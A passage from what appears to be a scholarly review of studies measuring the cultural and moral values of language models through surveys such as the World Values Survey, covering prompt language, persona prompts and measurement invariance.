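| Egypt | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| India | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
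| Iran | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| China | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.75 |

A model questioned in Hindi answered more like a German than like an Indian, and telling it in English to be Indian didn't help. Egypt is the exception, but the Egyptian survey omitted four of the questions, on homosexuality, prostitution, and sex before or outside marriage, so its figures cover fewer topics. In all eleven languages, the correlation with Germans' answers was between 0.67 and 0.83. The language changed many individual answers but left much of the overall pattern intact, which is some evidence of a default that persists across languages.

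Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested many more languages but only one model, GPT-4o-mini, and found a similar pull. They asked the model how justifiable 13 actions are, in the languages of the original surveys, and repeated each question ten times. The answers differed between languages, but they matched survey data best for English-speaking and Western European countries. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, the model's answers varied much less than people's and clustered in the range typical of Western countries. Its answers on political violence varied more than people's.

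The method explains part of the lost variety. Vicario and colleagues represented each country by the model's answers in the languages of its questionnaires, weighted by how many respondents used each language. Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon, Libya, Morocco and Tunisia used only Arabic, so they received identical model scores, and no model could have reproduced the differences between them in this design.

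Danish and Dutch are better test cases because each is spoken mainly in one country. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) compared three of Google's Gemma models and three OpenAI models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. They reasoned that Danish prompts should bring out Danish values if a model's values came from its training text, whereas later training in English should make the answers more American. The results fit neither explanation well. In Dutch, five of the six models gave answers closer to those of Americans than to those of Dutch people. In Danish, three gave answers closer to those of Americans than to those of Danes, and in Portuguese, none gave answers closer to those of Americans than to those of people in Portugal and Brazil.

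Their prompts asked the model to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and to report the responses. This tests what a model predicts people would say, with the language as the only hint about which people. A "US-centric" result therefore means that the model predicted the answers of something like an American public when it wrote in Dutch, which it might do without sharing American values.

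The best predictor of a model's match with local opinion was the consistency of its answers, rather than its ability in the language. This is partly mathematical, because if two rounds of a model's answers correlate at r, their correlation with any outside standard can hardly exceed √r. A model with a consistency of 0.25 therefore cannot score much above 0.5 for any country. If a model answers less consistently in Danish than in English, that alone will lower its measured match with Danish opinion when it is prompted in Danish.

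### Whether language or the choice of model matters more

In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu put 260 World Values Survey questions to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek's V3 in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, asking each question 300 times. They plotted the twelve combinations of model and language so that those with similar answers lay close together, and the combinations grouped by language rather than by model. An American and a Chinese model answering in Chinese gave answers closer to each other's than to their own answers in English.

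On most questions, however, a model's answers in English and Chinese overlapped heavily, and the large gaps came from a minority of questions. The chart also doesn't show how much of the variation comes from language and how much from the model, and the balance would probably differ for a more varied set of models. Under a single English prompt, Nguyen and Ahmad found GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini about 3.1 units apart on the Inglehart–Welzel map, further than many countries are from each other. For large general-purpose models answering in English or Chinese, language seems to matter more than the developer, but this can't yet be generalised to all models and languages.

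Some apparent effects of prompt language may come from translation. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté noticed that the official German questionnaire renders "having casual sex" as intercourse "with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships", while the Arabic one refers to sex outside a formal, marital relationship. A model with one consistent view could still answer these questions differently. People in Germany and Egypt read the same translations as the models, so the wording affects the human averages too, but the questions still aren't equivalent.

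The instructions around the questions are also a source of error, because they have no official translations. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté had volunteers correct machine translations, while Vicario and colleagues used ChatGPT. Even within English, a change of tone can move a model by more than two units on the map, so if an instruction sounds more brusque in Turkish, the resulting shift could be mistaken for an effect of the language.

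Han and Liu's two Chinese versions provide a partial check on whether small differences in wording caused most of the gap between English and Chinese answers. The survey teams in mainland China and Taiwan used separate questionnaires, yet the models answered both in nearly the same way. If wording caused most of the gap, those answers should have differed more. However, both versions could still depart from the English in the same way. A stronger test would use several independent translations into each language and compare the variation within each language with the variation between languages.

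Refusals also depend on language. When Rigouts Terryn and Bulté asked GPT-4 to reply from the perspective of a human, it gave usable answers 91% of the time in English but 36% in Persian. Its average answers in the two languages may therefore come from different mixes of questions.

### Assigning a nationality

In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, Luther and Brown (2025) tested prompt language and assigned nationality separately and together. They gave the VSM to two DeepSeek and four GPT models, including GPT-5, in English and simplified Chinese, and collected 20 completed questionnaires for each condition. The table shows the average distance from China's published scores, in points per dimension.

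| Prompt | Distance from China |
|---|---|
| English, no nationality | 37.5 |
| Chinese, no nationality | 31.8 |
| Chinese, as a Chinese person | 29.4 |
| English, as a Chinese person | 26.3 |

As in the larger study by Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, the models imitated a nationality better in English than in the country's own language. One possible reason is that much of the models' training text about national character was written in English by outsiders. Some of the role-play in the larger study fits this explanation. Gemini, playing a Dutch person, gave its ideal job as leading bicycle tours past windmills and cheese factories, and Llama, playing a Russian, several times began its answer with "Comrade".

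Both DeepSeek models stayed closer to the United States than to China in all six combinations of language and nationality. This counts against the idea that a model takes on the values of the country where its developers work. GPT-4 was the only model whose answers to the plain English prompt were closer to China. These comparisons depend on the constants in Hofstede's formulas, which Luther and Brown set so that the results would fall roughly between 0 and 100. They also reworded the questions to ask about "the average person", so even the prompts that assigned no nationality tested beliefs about people in general.

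Khan and colleagues reached a much more negative conclusion. They infer that people from another country are a better guide to a nation's opinions than a model answering as someone from that nation. They told five models to answer 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions as people from 15 countries, then compared the models' distance from the human populations with the populations' distance from each other. The models were 6.14 times as far from people as the populations were from each other with a prompt from earlier research, and 1.94 times as far with a prompt that software had optimised using real survey answers.

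That is a reason to be cautious about replacing a national survey with a model. It's weaker evidence that the role-play failed, because the comparison is between single answers and what appear to be national averages. Khan and colleagues put the spread between countries at 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. If answers within a country have a standard deviation of about 0.3, a real citizen would typically be about 0.3 away from their own country's average, or two to three times the spread between countries. A real Brazilian answering alone might therefore represent Brazil no better than the models did with the optimised prompt.

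The ratio of 6.14 is too high for this explanation. Multiplying 0.114 by 6.14 gives a distance of 0.70 from the national average, while a model choosing at random among four options would usually be about 0.4 away. A result worse than guessing suggests that the models misread the prompt or the direction of the scale, which would also explain why a better prompt removed most of the gap. The experiment shows that a persona prompt can go badly wrong, but the first ratio probably doesn't measure how little the models know about other countries.

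### When the country's language does help

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, obtained the opposite result on language. They tested eight models on ten countries with three kinds of English prompt: a plain one, one that assigned a nationality, and one that also included five examples of the country's real answers. Translating the prompt into the country's language improved the match with its people's answers in more than 82% of the 240 combinations.

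The models had to state what percentage of people would choose each option. The score is 1 minus the average Wasserstein distance, measured as a share of the scale's length, so 1 is a perfect match. These are some of the results on 144 WVS questions.

| Prompt | China, all models | China, GPT-5 | Germany, all models | Germany, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.812 | 0.835 | 0.841 | 0.883 |
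| Country's language | 0.837 | 0.860 | 0.861 | 0.880 |
| English, with nationality | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.861 | 0.913 |
| Country's language, with nationality | 0.859 | 0.898 | 0.877 | 0.913 |

On average, the prompt language helped about as much as naming the country, and the two together helped more than either alone. But the gains were only about 0.02, and a count of successes weights tiny and large gains equally. For GPT-5, the prompt language added almost nothing once the prompt named the country, which is closer to what Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found.

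The difference in task probably explains much of the disagreement. When a request for percentages doesn't name a country, it's unclear whose opinions the model should describe, and writing the request in Chinese suggests Chinese speakers. The language would then be a clue to the intended population and wouldn't change the model's values. This can't be the full explanation, because the average model also improved when the prompt had already named the country.

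The measures differ too. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté tested whether answers rise and fall across countries in the right pattern, while Liu and colleagues measured closeness to one country at a time. If Chinese prompts only made a model's estimates less extreme, they would move it closer to China but also to many other countries. To rule this out, one would have to show that Chinese prompts improve the match with China more than with, say, Germany.

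### Assigning an occupation

Models also change their answers when a prompt assigns them an occupation instead of a nationality. In *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026) asked five open models the ten map questions for each of 234 occupations, with prompts such as "You are an average human being working as an accountant". When they averaged the results by field, most fields stayed on the self-expression side of the map, many of them near Protestant Europe. Accounting, insurance and cybersecurity moved towards secular values and the Confucian countries. Religion and theology moved towards traditional values, and law enforcement and construction were nearer the centre.

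The models were probably using what they had learned about accountants and clergy, much of which may be stereotype, rather than changing their own values, which would have to be very unstable to shift with a job title. Eren and colleagues compared the answers with the positions of countries, so the results can't show whether real accountants answer this way. The narrow range of the answers is more informative about the models, because it suggests that something other than the assigned role keeps them in one part of the map. That could be a default disposition or the wording that accompanied every occupation, such as "average human being" or "average person".

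### Models as superpositions of perspectives

Some researchers doubt that a model has a single default set of values. In *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023), Kovač and colleagues proposed that a model, unlike a person, contains many perspectives at once because it has learned to continue text by many kinds of writers. In their view, the context determines which of these perspectives shape the answer.

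Suppose a model's average answer is a weighted mean of two perspectives, a permissive one that rates abortion at 8 and a traditional one that rates it at 2. If an ordinary English prompt gives them weights of 70% and 30%, the average is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2. If another context changes the weights to 40% and 60%, the average falls to 4.4, although neither perspective has changed. An average near 6 would then be like the Andorran mean, because it would fall between the two ratings without matching either perspective.

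If this view is right, a model's expressed values should shift even when the context has nothing to do with values. Kovač and colleagues called these "unexpected perspective shift effects", and Rigouts Terryn and Bulté cite them as a known problem with giving questionnaires to models. The changes caused by tone and answer format fit this prediction, and so do the differences between languages. A prompt should also be able to bring out a chosen perspective, though not equally well for every perspective or model.

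But the idea is hard to test unless it also specifies how much weight each perspective gets, because otherwise any answer could be attributed to some perspective. The results on language and nationality suggest that the weights are very uneven. Ten models matched Germans better than Indians even when prompted in Hindi, and DeepSeek's models stayed closer to the United States while playing Chinese citizens. If all perspectives were equally available, such prompts should have moved the models' answers much further.

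People mostly use a model as an assistant that its developer has trained to behave in a particular way, and they rarely ask it to be Japanese or an accountant. Whatever mixture of perspectives lies behind its answers, the assistant still gives some answers more often than others in ordinary use, and a researcher can measure that. In the example, 6.2 accurately describes how the model answers ordinary English prompts, which matters to the people who use it that way.

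The reply works only if the researcher says which uses count as ordinary. A default measured in English doesn't show what the same assistant tells people who write in Arabic, and an average over both languages might not describe the answers either group gets. "The model's values" is then shorthand for its values in a stated range of languages and settings. How useful the shorthand is depends on how much the answers vary within that range.

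### What a score under a persona prompt can show

When a model is told to answer as an Egyptian and its answers match Egyptian survey data, that is evidence that it can reproduce Egyptian opinion on request. This ability is useful for simulating survey respondents, but it isn't evidence that the model holds Egyptian values. A sociologist can likewise estimate accurately how Japanese people will answer a survey without sharing their values. If a newer version of the model matches the data better, the reason may only be that it knows more or follows instructions better.

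A poor match is harder to interpret, because the model may lack accurate information about Egyptians' views, or may have it and not use it when answering as an Egyptian. Also asking the model to estimate how Egyptians answered would help to separate these cases. In the 2018 survey, 67.4% of Egyptians said that abortion is never justifiable. If a model estimates this share correctly but keeps answering 5 as an Egyptian, it has the information, and something else, perhaps its default answer, is affecting its response. If it also estimates that Egyptians' answers centre on 5, the mismatch comes from inaccurate information.

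Persona prompts can therefore provide indirect evidence about a model's default answers, if the same pattern appears across many different roles and the model's knowledge doesn't explain it. Direct evidence has to come from prompts that assign no role, in the languages and settings where people use the model, because a model that imitates Egyptians perfectly may still answer 6 when it isn't given a role.

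## Whether a survey measures the same thing in models and in people

Suppose a model with no assigned role rates the justifiability of abortion at 6, close to the Andorran mean of 6.1, and keeps doing so when researchers reword the prompt or reverse the scale. The two numbers could still mean different things, just as 30 degrees is hot in Celsius and freezing in Fahrenheit. Survey researchers have the same worry when they compare countries, and they call the condition for a fair comparison measurement invariance. They can test it by examining how thousands of people answer. Testing it on a model is much harder, partly because it is unclear what counts as a respondent.

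### The definition

Measurement invariance means that people with the same level of a trait answer alike, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, write this as

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w).

Here x is the answer, w is the respondent's level of the trait, and v is the group. F gives the probability that a respondent answers x or lower. The left side covers people in group v who have trait level w, and the right side covers everyone with that level. If the two sides are equal for every answer, group and level, a researcher who knows a respondent's trait level learns nothing more about the answer from hearing that the respondent is Andorran.

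Nobody can observe w directly, so researchers test the condition through a model of how a trait produces answers. The usual choice is the factor model, which treats each answer as a straight line plus noise:

x = τ + λξ + ε.

The trait is now ξ. The loading λ is how many points the answer rises when the trait rises by one unit. The intercept τ is the expected answer from someone whose trait is zero, and ε is everything else that affects the answer.

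When items share a trait, their answers tend to move together, and the correlations between them depend on their loadings. If the items and the trait are standardised and the items have nothing else in common, the correlation between two items is the product of their loadings, so two items with loadings of 0.6 correlate at 0.36, and two with loadings of 0.25 correlate at about 0.06. Factor analysis estimates the loadings from these correlations.

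### Configural, metric and scalar invariance

Researchers distinguish three main levels of invariance, each of which adds a requirement to the one above it.

| Level | What must be the same in both groups | What a researcher may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which trait | The broad structure of the answers |
| Metric | Also the loadings (λ) | Relationships, such as how strongly the trait rises with education |
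| Scalar | Also the intercepts (τ) | Average levels of the trait |

Multi-group factor analysis tests the levels in this order. The software first fits the factor model to both groups, assigning the same items to the same traits but letting the loadings and intercepts differ. If the factor model fits badly, the groups fail at the configural level and the test stops. Otherwise the software forces the loadings to be equal across groups, then the intercepts as well, and the researcher checks how much worse the factor model reproduces the data each time. Researchers often measure this with the comparative fit index (CFI), which runs from 0 to 1. By a widely used rule, a level fails if it lowers the CFI by more than 0.010.

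The full definition is slightly stricter than the scalar level because it also requires the noise to have the same spread in both groups. Comparing averages does not require equal spread, since the noise averages out to zero.

### How equal traits produce unequal scores

Translation differences, like those between the Arabic and German questions about casual sex, can give groups different intercepts. Suppose countries A and B both have an average permissiveness of 2, but B's questionnaire describes casual sex in harsher terms. Each mean in the table is the intercept plus the loading times 2.

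| Item | Loading | Intercept in A | Intercept in B | Mean in A | Mean in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divorce | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Abortion | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Casual sex | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| All three | 1.0 | 2.33 | 1.83 | 4.33 | 3.83 |

Country B scores half a point lower although its people are just as permissive. A researcher who applied A's intercepts to B would estimate B's trait level as 3.83 − 2.33 = 1.5 instead of 2. Comparisons within each country would still be sound. In both countries, a person one unit higher on the trait scores one point higher on average, so a researcher could correctly find that permissiveness rises equally fast with education in A and B. Metric invariance is therefore enough for comparing relationships but not averages.

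An alignment score that measures a model's distance from a country's mean compares levels, so it needs scalar invariance. Suppose the abortion item has a loading of 1 and an intercept of 4 in every country. The average trait level is then 2.1 in Andorra and −0.5 in Malaysia. If the same intercept applies to the model, its answer of 6 implies a trait level of 2.0, close to Andorra's. But if something about the model raises its answer by 1.5 points whatever its trait level, its intercept is 5.5 and its trait level is 0.5, which is closer to Malaysia's.

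An answer of 6 can't identify the intercept by itself, because the intercept τ, the loading λ and the trait level ξ are all unknown in the equation 6 = τ + λξ. Asking more questions keyed in the same direction doesn't help, because a constant bias would still look like a higher trait level. Comparing whole distributions of answers requires more than scalar invariance, because the result also depends on the spread of the answers.

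### Tests of value surveys on people

Value surveys often fail these tests even when all the respondents are human. According to Wightman and colleagues, Alemán and Woods warned in 2016 that the value orientations researchers derive from the WVS lack configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. This means that in many countries the items do not group together in the expected way. Comparing Finland with Andorra is therefore more defensible than comparing either with Ethiopia. A claim that a model is closer to Finns than to Ethiopians relies on a scale that may not work the same way in both countries, even if it works for the model.

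In 2018 Sokolov tested the political scientist Christian Welzel's index of emancipative values, which combines WVS items on autonomy, equality, personal choice and having a voice. Didenko and colleagues report that the index was not invariant across countries or cultural zones. Only the items on personal choice, which concern abortion, divorce and homosexuality, worked equivalently across countries. The abortion item therefore belongs to the most comparable part of the index. This does little to support comparisons on the Inglehart–Welzel map as a whole, which combines abortion and homosexuality with quite different topics, such as national pride and petitions.

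The short PVQ in the European Social Survey has done better. Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz tested it across 20 countries in 2008 and found metric invariance, although they had to merge some neighbouring values. Researchers can therefore compare how values relate to age or voting in different countries. Scalar invariance held only for subsets of countries, so researchers could not safely compare the average importance of a value across all 20. Most alignment scores compare averages in this way and add a model to the comparison.

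### Whether a failed test matters

Welzel and colleagues defended country comparisons in *Non-invariance? An Overstated Problem With Misconceived Causes*, and Meuleman and colleagues replied. The two groups disagree about what a failed invariance test means, whether the items in a value index need to correlate, and whether successful predictions can replace invariance.

Invariance tests rely on how items correlate within each country. Welzel and colleagues argue that these correlations can differ for purely arithmetical reasons, even if people everywhere understand the questions the same way. In Ethiopia, 87.1% of respondents chose 1 on abortion, so fewer than 160 people gave any other answer. If a yes-or-no item split Ethiopians evenly, its correlation with whether they chose 1 on abortion could not exceed about 0.38, however closely the two attitudes were related. A low correlation would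 then come from answers crowding at the end of the scale. Meuleman and colleagues reply that factor models for ordered answer categories can allow for such crowding. That answers much of the objection, though no method can recover much information from an item that nearly everyone answers alike.

Welzel and colleagues also question whether a single trait has to cause all the answers. A consumer price index combines bread and rent, even though their prices need not rise and fall together. If emancipative values are a similar composite, weak correlations between the parts are not a defect. The reply is that a composite still needs a reason for including each part. Economists include prices because households pay them, but a researcher who adds up attitudes to divorce, free speech and gender equality needs a theory of why these belong in one number. Researchers who don't require the parts to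 correlate also lose one way to detect an item that doesn't belong.

The main disagreement is over whether country scores can be validated by how well they predict facts outside the survey, such as how democratic a country is. Welzel and colleagues argue that if the scores predict such facts in the way the theory implies, non-invariance has done no practical harm. Meuleman and colleagues respond that such a correlation supports the scores only if they are already comparable, because bias can also produce it. Suppose four countries have the same trait level, but bias raises their survey averages by 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 points. If they score 2, 4, 6 and 8 on an index of democracy, the survey averages predict the democracy scores perfectly, even though the countries do not differ in the trait.

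This is a realistic possibility, because response styles vary with features of countries such as individualism. So Meuleman and colleagues are right that prediction alone doesn't establish comparability. But bias is a less plausible explanation when a score predicts many unrelated facts, because the bias would have to correlate with all of them. Prediction is therefore evidence for a scale, though weaker evidence than Welzel and colleagues suggest.

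### Approximate invariance

Exact equality is hard to meet across dozens of countries. With large samples, a test can reject it because of differences too small to affect any conclusion. The statisticians Bengt Muthén and Tihomir Asparouhov proposed approximate invariance, which allows loadings and intercepts to differ slightly between groups. The researcher states in advance how large the differences may be. For example, if they centre on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, about 95% of them would lie between −0.2 and 0.2.

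If the data fit this assumption, the researcher can compare averages within a known margin. If three items have independent differences of that size, the error in a country's average has a standard deviation of 0.1/√3, or about 0.06 points. This error hardly matters when the averages are 1.7 and 6.1, as for Ethiopia and Andorra on abortion, but it could easily reverse the order of two countries 0.05 points apart. The 1.5-point intercept difference for casual sex in the earlier example would be too large even for this looser assumption.

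Welzel and colleagues are right that a failed test of exact invariance doesn't show that a comparison is badly wrong. Testing for approximate invariance, a looser standard, can show how wrong it might be, but it still needs enough respondents in each group to estimate the differences.

### Why prediction cannot yet rescue comparisons with models

Welzel's defence requires many cases and facts about each that come from outside the survey. Researchers can check survey scores for about a hundred countries against election records, laws and birth rates. For a language model, the readily available facts are its developer, size and release date, and no theory predicts how trust in other people or acceptance of divorce should vary with them.

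A country's position on the self-expression axis might predict how democratic it is, but that would support the scale only for the cases in which researchers tested the prediction. No similar test is possible for GPT-4o-mini's position of 6.05, because the model has no government.

The closest equivalent for a model would be its conduct elsewhere, such as the advice it gives about an unwanted pregnancy or how it summarises a dispute over religion in schools. Researchers could collect such evidence for many models. But they would then need to observe the same behaviour that the survey was supposed to reveal with less work, and a link to behaviour would still not show that a model's 6 means the same as an Andorran's 6. It would support comparisons among models, which require invariance only between models.

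### Who counts as a respondent

Like Cronbach's alpha, factor analysis requires many respondents whose answers differ, so researchers who apply it to models have to decide what to treat as a respondent. Their choice determines where the differences come from and what the results describe.

| Each respondent is | Why the answers differ | What a factor would describe |
|---|---|---|
| A different model | Training data and post-training | Differences between models |
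| One of many repeated runs of a model | Random sampling | Variation around one model's usual answers |
| A persona played by a model | The descriptions that researchers supply | How the model associates answers with kinds of people |

#### Different models

Treating each model as a person comes closest to how psychologists validate tests, but there are few models to study. *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (2024) correlated Schwartz's values across 17 models. With 17 cases, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.79. Seventeen models are also far too few for a factor analysis of the 57-item PVQ, which depends on 1,596 correlations between pairs of items.

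Collecting more models doesn't necessarily solve this. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, note that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of which derive from very few pre-trained ones. It is unclear what a representative sample of models would be. They also warn that a test may not measure the same thing in the same way across models, since developers train them differently. Even ranking models by self-expression therefore assumes that the survey measures it the same way in each model, and that assumption needs testing.

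The best evidence from testing models comes from Meyer and colleagues, who found that response bias explains most of the differences between 56 models on a personality inventory. This counts against the inventory measuring the same thing in models as in people. Still, factor analysis of such data would miss any trait that all the models have to the same degree.

#### Repeated runs

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, treated a model as a population and each run as a person drawn from it. They gave two personality questionnaires to 365 British people and ran the same questionnaires about 400 times on each of three GPT models. One was the 60-item HEXACO, which measures six traits including honesty and humility, and the other measured dark traits such as sadistic cruelty.

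The human participants' answers to the HEXACO largely grouped as the theory predicts, although the formal fit was mediocre. The answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not group this way, and for both models the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, regardless of the trait they were meant to measure. The software produced impossible correlations above 1 for GPT-3.5 and found no solution for GPT-4. Because the analysis failed at this preliminary step for both models, Peereboom and colleagues could not run a multi-group test.

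In GPT-3.5's answers, honesty and humility correlated at about +0.4 with each of the dark traits, whereas in people's answers the correlations ranged from −0.33 to −0.57. Average scores alone would have hidden this difference. They suggested that the models were more agreeable and open than people, and that GPT-3.5 was unusually cruel. A reader who saw only the cruelty score might have taken it as a safety warning, although nothing suggested that the items measured cruelty in this model.

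Repeated runs cannot show whether the models lack such traits altogether, as Peereboom and colleagues suggest they may. If a person with settled values answered the PVQ 400 times, forgetting each round before the next, the answers would differ only because of slips and indecision, so factor analysis would find little or no structure. The person would still have values, which would show in the answers that stayed the same. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can estimate the structure properly if a model is more like one individual than like a population.

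The same difficulty affects an example in the 2026 paper by Sühr and colleagues. In a human sample, the item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait accounted for 36% of the variation in people's answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25 and the trait accounted for about 6%. The researchers infer that, if GPT-4 counts as a population, the item can't be used to measure its personality. But if GPT-4 counts as one respondent, its open-mindedness would hardly vary from run to run, so a low loading is to be expected.

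Stable models are also the hardest to test in this way, because repeated runs reveal less about what the answers measure when the answers vary less. The newest model in Peereboom and colleagues' study, GPT-4 Turbo, gave the same answer to some items in every run, which made factor analysis impossible. For the same reason, Sühr and colleagues had to drop 18 of the 60 items for GPT-4.

#### Personas

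Giving a language model different personas makes its answers vary, even when it answers each prompt the same way every time. In 2023, Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a Big Five questionnaire under 100 short persona descriptions, with statements such as "I love to hike". None of the models' answers showed the five separate traits seen in people's answers to the questionnaire. When the researchers fitted the full five-trait statistical model to the answers, the comparative fit index (CFI) ranged from 0.24 to 0.58, far below the 0.95 they took as acceptable. The CFI for a comparable human dataset was 0.71, also below that threshold.

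GPT-4's answers had a high Cronbach's alpha even though they fit the measurement model poorly. With all the questions in one conversation, its average alpha was 0.92, compared with 0.87 for people, but its CFI for the full model was 0.58. Alpha assumes that the items measure a single trait, so it can't show whether they do.

This was a demanding test of models that are now old, and the personas gave them little relevant information. Knowing that someone likes hiking barely helps predict whether they are anxious or tidy. Later studies gave models more relevant information and got better but still incomplete results.

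### Newer tests with simulated people

*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) uses full multi-group tests to compare British respondents with personas of the same ages and genders, played by GPT-4o-mini. One questionnaire asked how much people notice the effects of climate change in daily life, and another asked how competent they feel with digital technology. These are the CFI values at each level.

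| Level | Noticing climate change | Digital competence |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | 0.894 | 0.953 |
| Metric | 0.853 | 0.937 |
| Scalar | 0.762 | 0.906 |

The climate questionnaire's fit was unacceptable even at the configural level. The digital questionnaire passed that level, narrowly missed the CFI limit at the metric level, and failed at the scalar level. A later study in the same paper passed at the scalar level. The researchers averaged each persona's answers over three prompts but did not do this for the human respondents, which may explain some of the misfit.

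The climate questionnaire also shows why a close match in scores is poor evidence of a shared trait. The typical scores of people and personas did not differ significantly on any of its four subscales, yet the items grouped differently. On the digital questionnaire, the items grouped the same way, but the scores differed on every subscale. An alignment score based on averages would have rated the climate questionnaire higher, even though it failed at the lowest level.

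Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave models much richer descriptions. A digital twin is a persona based on one real person's earlier survey answers, which the model uses to predict that person's answers to new questions. They tested four models, including Gemma 4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, using a method that groups items by their network of correlations. In the main comparison, Gemma 4 reproduced the five-trait structure regardless of how much information it received, and the other models did so in some conditions.

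None of the human–twin comparisons reached the metric level. More than half the items had significantly different loadings in humans and twins, and the loadings were often stronger in the twins. A twin of an anxious person may therefore give anxious answers more uniformly than the person does. In a second dataset, even the human answers did not separate cleanly into five traits, so the human structure also varies between samples.

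All these questionnaires concern personality, skills or perceptions. Direct invariance tests between people and models on the WVS, the VSM or the PVQ are hard to find, and the nearest example uses the European Social Survey. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave nine recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, profiles of real British respondents. The factor model fitted the human answers adequately, but the invariance test could not be run because every model left some answer categories unused. On one immigration question, people used all eleven options, while GPT-5.6 Sol used only 6 to 10.

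A test for ordered answers has to estimate where each category ends and the next begins, which is impossible for a category that nobody chose. Merging categories would let the software run, but it would discard the most obvious difference between the two groups. The unused categories show that the models used the scale differently from the people they were simulating, which makes scalar invariance less plausible. This is not the same as a failed invariance test, and it doesn't reveal whether the items group in the same way.

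Chidichimo and colleagues also built an artificial population without a language model by drawing the answer to each personality item separately from the human distribution. It matched people closely on every item. But because the answers were independent, it reproduced the correlations between traits poorly. Its average error was 0.17, compared with 0.04 for a control that preserved the links between items. This population would score highly on a similarity measure that compares distributions one question at a time, as on GlobalOpinionQA, even though its answers express no traits.

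### Recovering the structure of Schwartz's values

*Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025) reports the most encouraging result for value surveys. Schwartz's theory arranges values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as self-direction and stimulation, tend to matter to the same people, while opposite ones, such as self-direction and conformity, tend to conflict. To test whether models' answers show this pattern, the researchers gave the 57-item PVQ to six models, 300 times under each of five prompts, and compared the results with data from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups.

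One prompt contained only the questionnaire's instructions. The others asked the model to answer as a person with a certain name, as someone with a given age, gender, occupation and hobby, as a character the model had invented, or as a person with a stated value, such as "obeying all rules and laws" (the value anchor). When the model received only the instructions, the correlations between values did not resemble people's. With value anchors, both the ranking of the values and the correlations between them came close to the human pattern.

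The plain prompt's failure and the anchors' success are both weak evidence about whether the model has a value structure. The first result again relies on repeated runs of one model, and in the second, the researchers supplied the differences in values themselves. A model told to obey all rules has to rate conformity highly. To reproduce the circle, it must also know that someone who obeys all rules probably values security and cares less about independence. The anchor didn't supply this knowledge of how human values fit together. But, as with any persona prompt, a model can know how such a person would answer without sharing their values.

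The wording of the items is enough to recover some of the structure. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) reports that embeddings, which are numerical representations of the items' text, recover the value dimensions about as well as human answers do. Embeddings place sentences with similar meanings close together and involve no survey answers. Because the PVQ's items for one value have similar meanings, a model could reproduce much of the circle by giving similar answers to similar sentences.

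Rozen and colleagues asked whether models can simulate a population with coherent values, and their result is a success for that purpose. It does not establish that a model's own score means the same thing as a person's. They compared rankings and correlations without estimating intercepts, so even a perfect match would not show whether a model's 5 on benevolence corresponds to a human 5.

Across these studies, models reproduced more of the human structure when their personas contained more information about the trait. Personas with details such as hiking produced almost none of it, those with earlier survey answers produced part of it, and those with a stated value produced most of it. The studies used different models and questionnaires, so this is only a rough pattern, but it suggests that much of the structure comes from what researchers put in the prompt.

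### Map items that refer to a human life

There is no direct test of invariance, but the content of the questions gives some indication of where it is most likely to fail. Of the five items that mainly determine a position on the self-expression axis, two ask respondents about their own lives, namely how happy they are and whether they have signed a petition. A person who answers "have done" to the petition question is reporting a past act, but a model has not signed a petition in the ordinary sense. Its answer may instead express approval of petitions, describe a typical citizen, or follow from an instruction to be an average human being.

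There is no reason to expect a model's intercept for such an item to match a person's, and it may not even be constant within one model. If a model switches between answering the happiness question as a human and as an AI, as GPT-4 did when asked about leisure, its position on the map can move a long way even though its outlook has not changed.

The questions on homosexuality and national goals ask for a judgement, which a model can express without claiming to have lived a human life. The trust question can be read either as asking for a judgement about people in general or as asking for a report of how careful one has to be. Researchers could recalculate the models' positions using only the items that ask for judgements. If most models remained on the self-expression side, that result would be easier to interpret than one that depends on whether a chatbot says it has signed a petition.

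## Whether national-culture dimensions are a sound standard of comparison

Even if a 6 from a model meant the same as a 6 from an Andorran, an alignment score would still depend on the number used to represent Andorra. For a single survey item, that number is the average of Andorrans' answers to the same question. Hofstede's dimensions are less direct because each combines several items into a score that describes a country rather than any individual in it. Many studies of language models use the published scores as their standard, although researchers who study people have argued about them for decades.

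### From a staff survey to six dimensions

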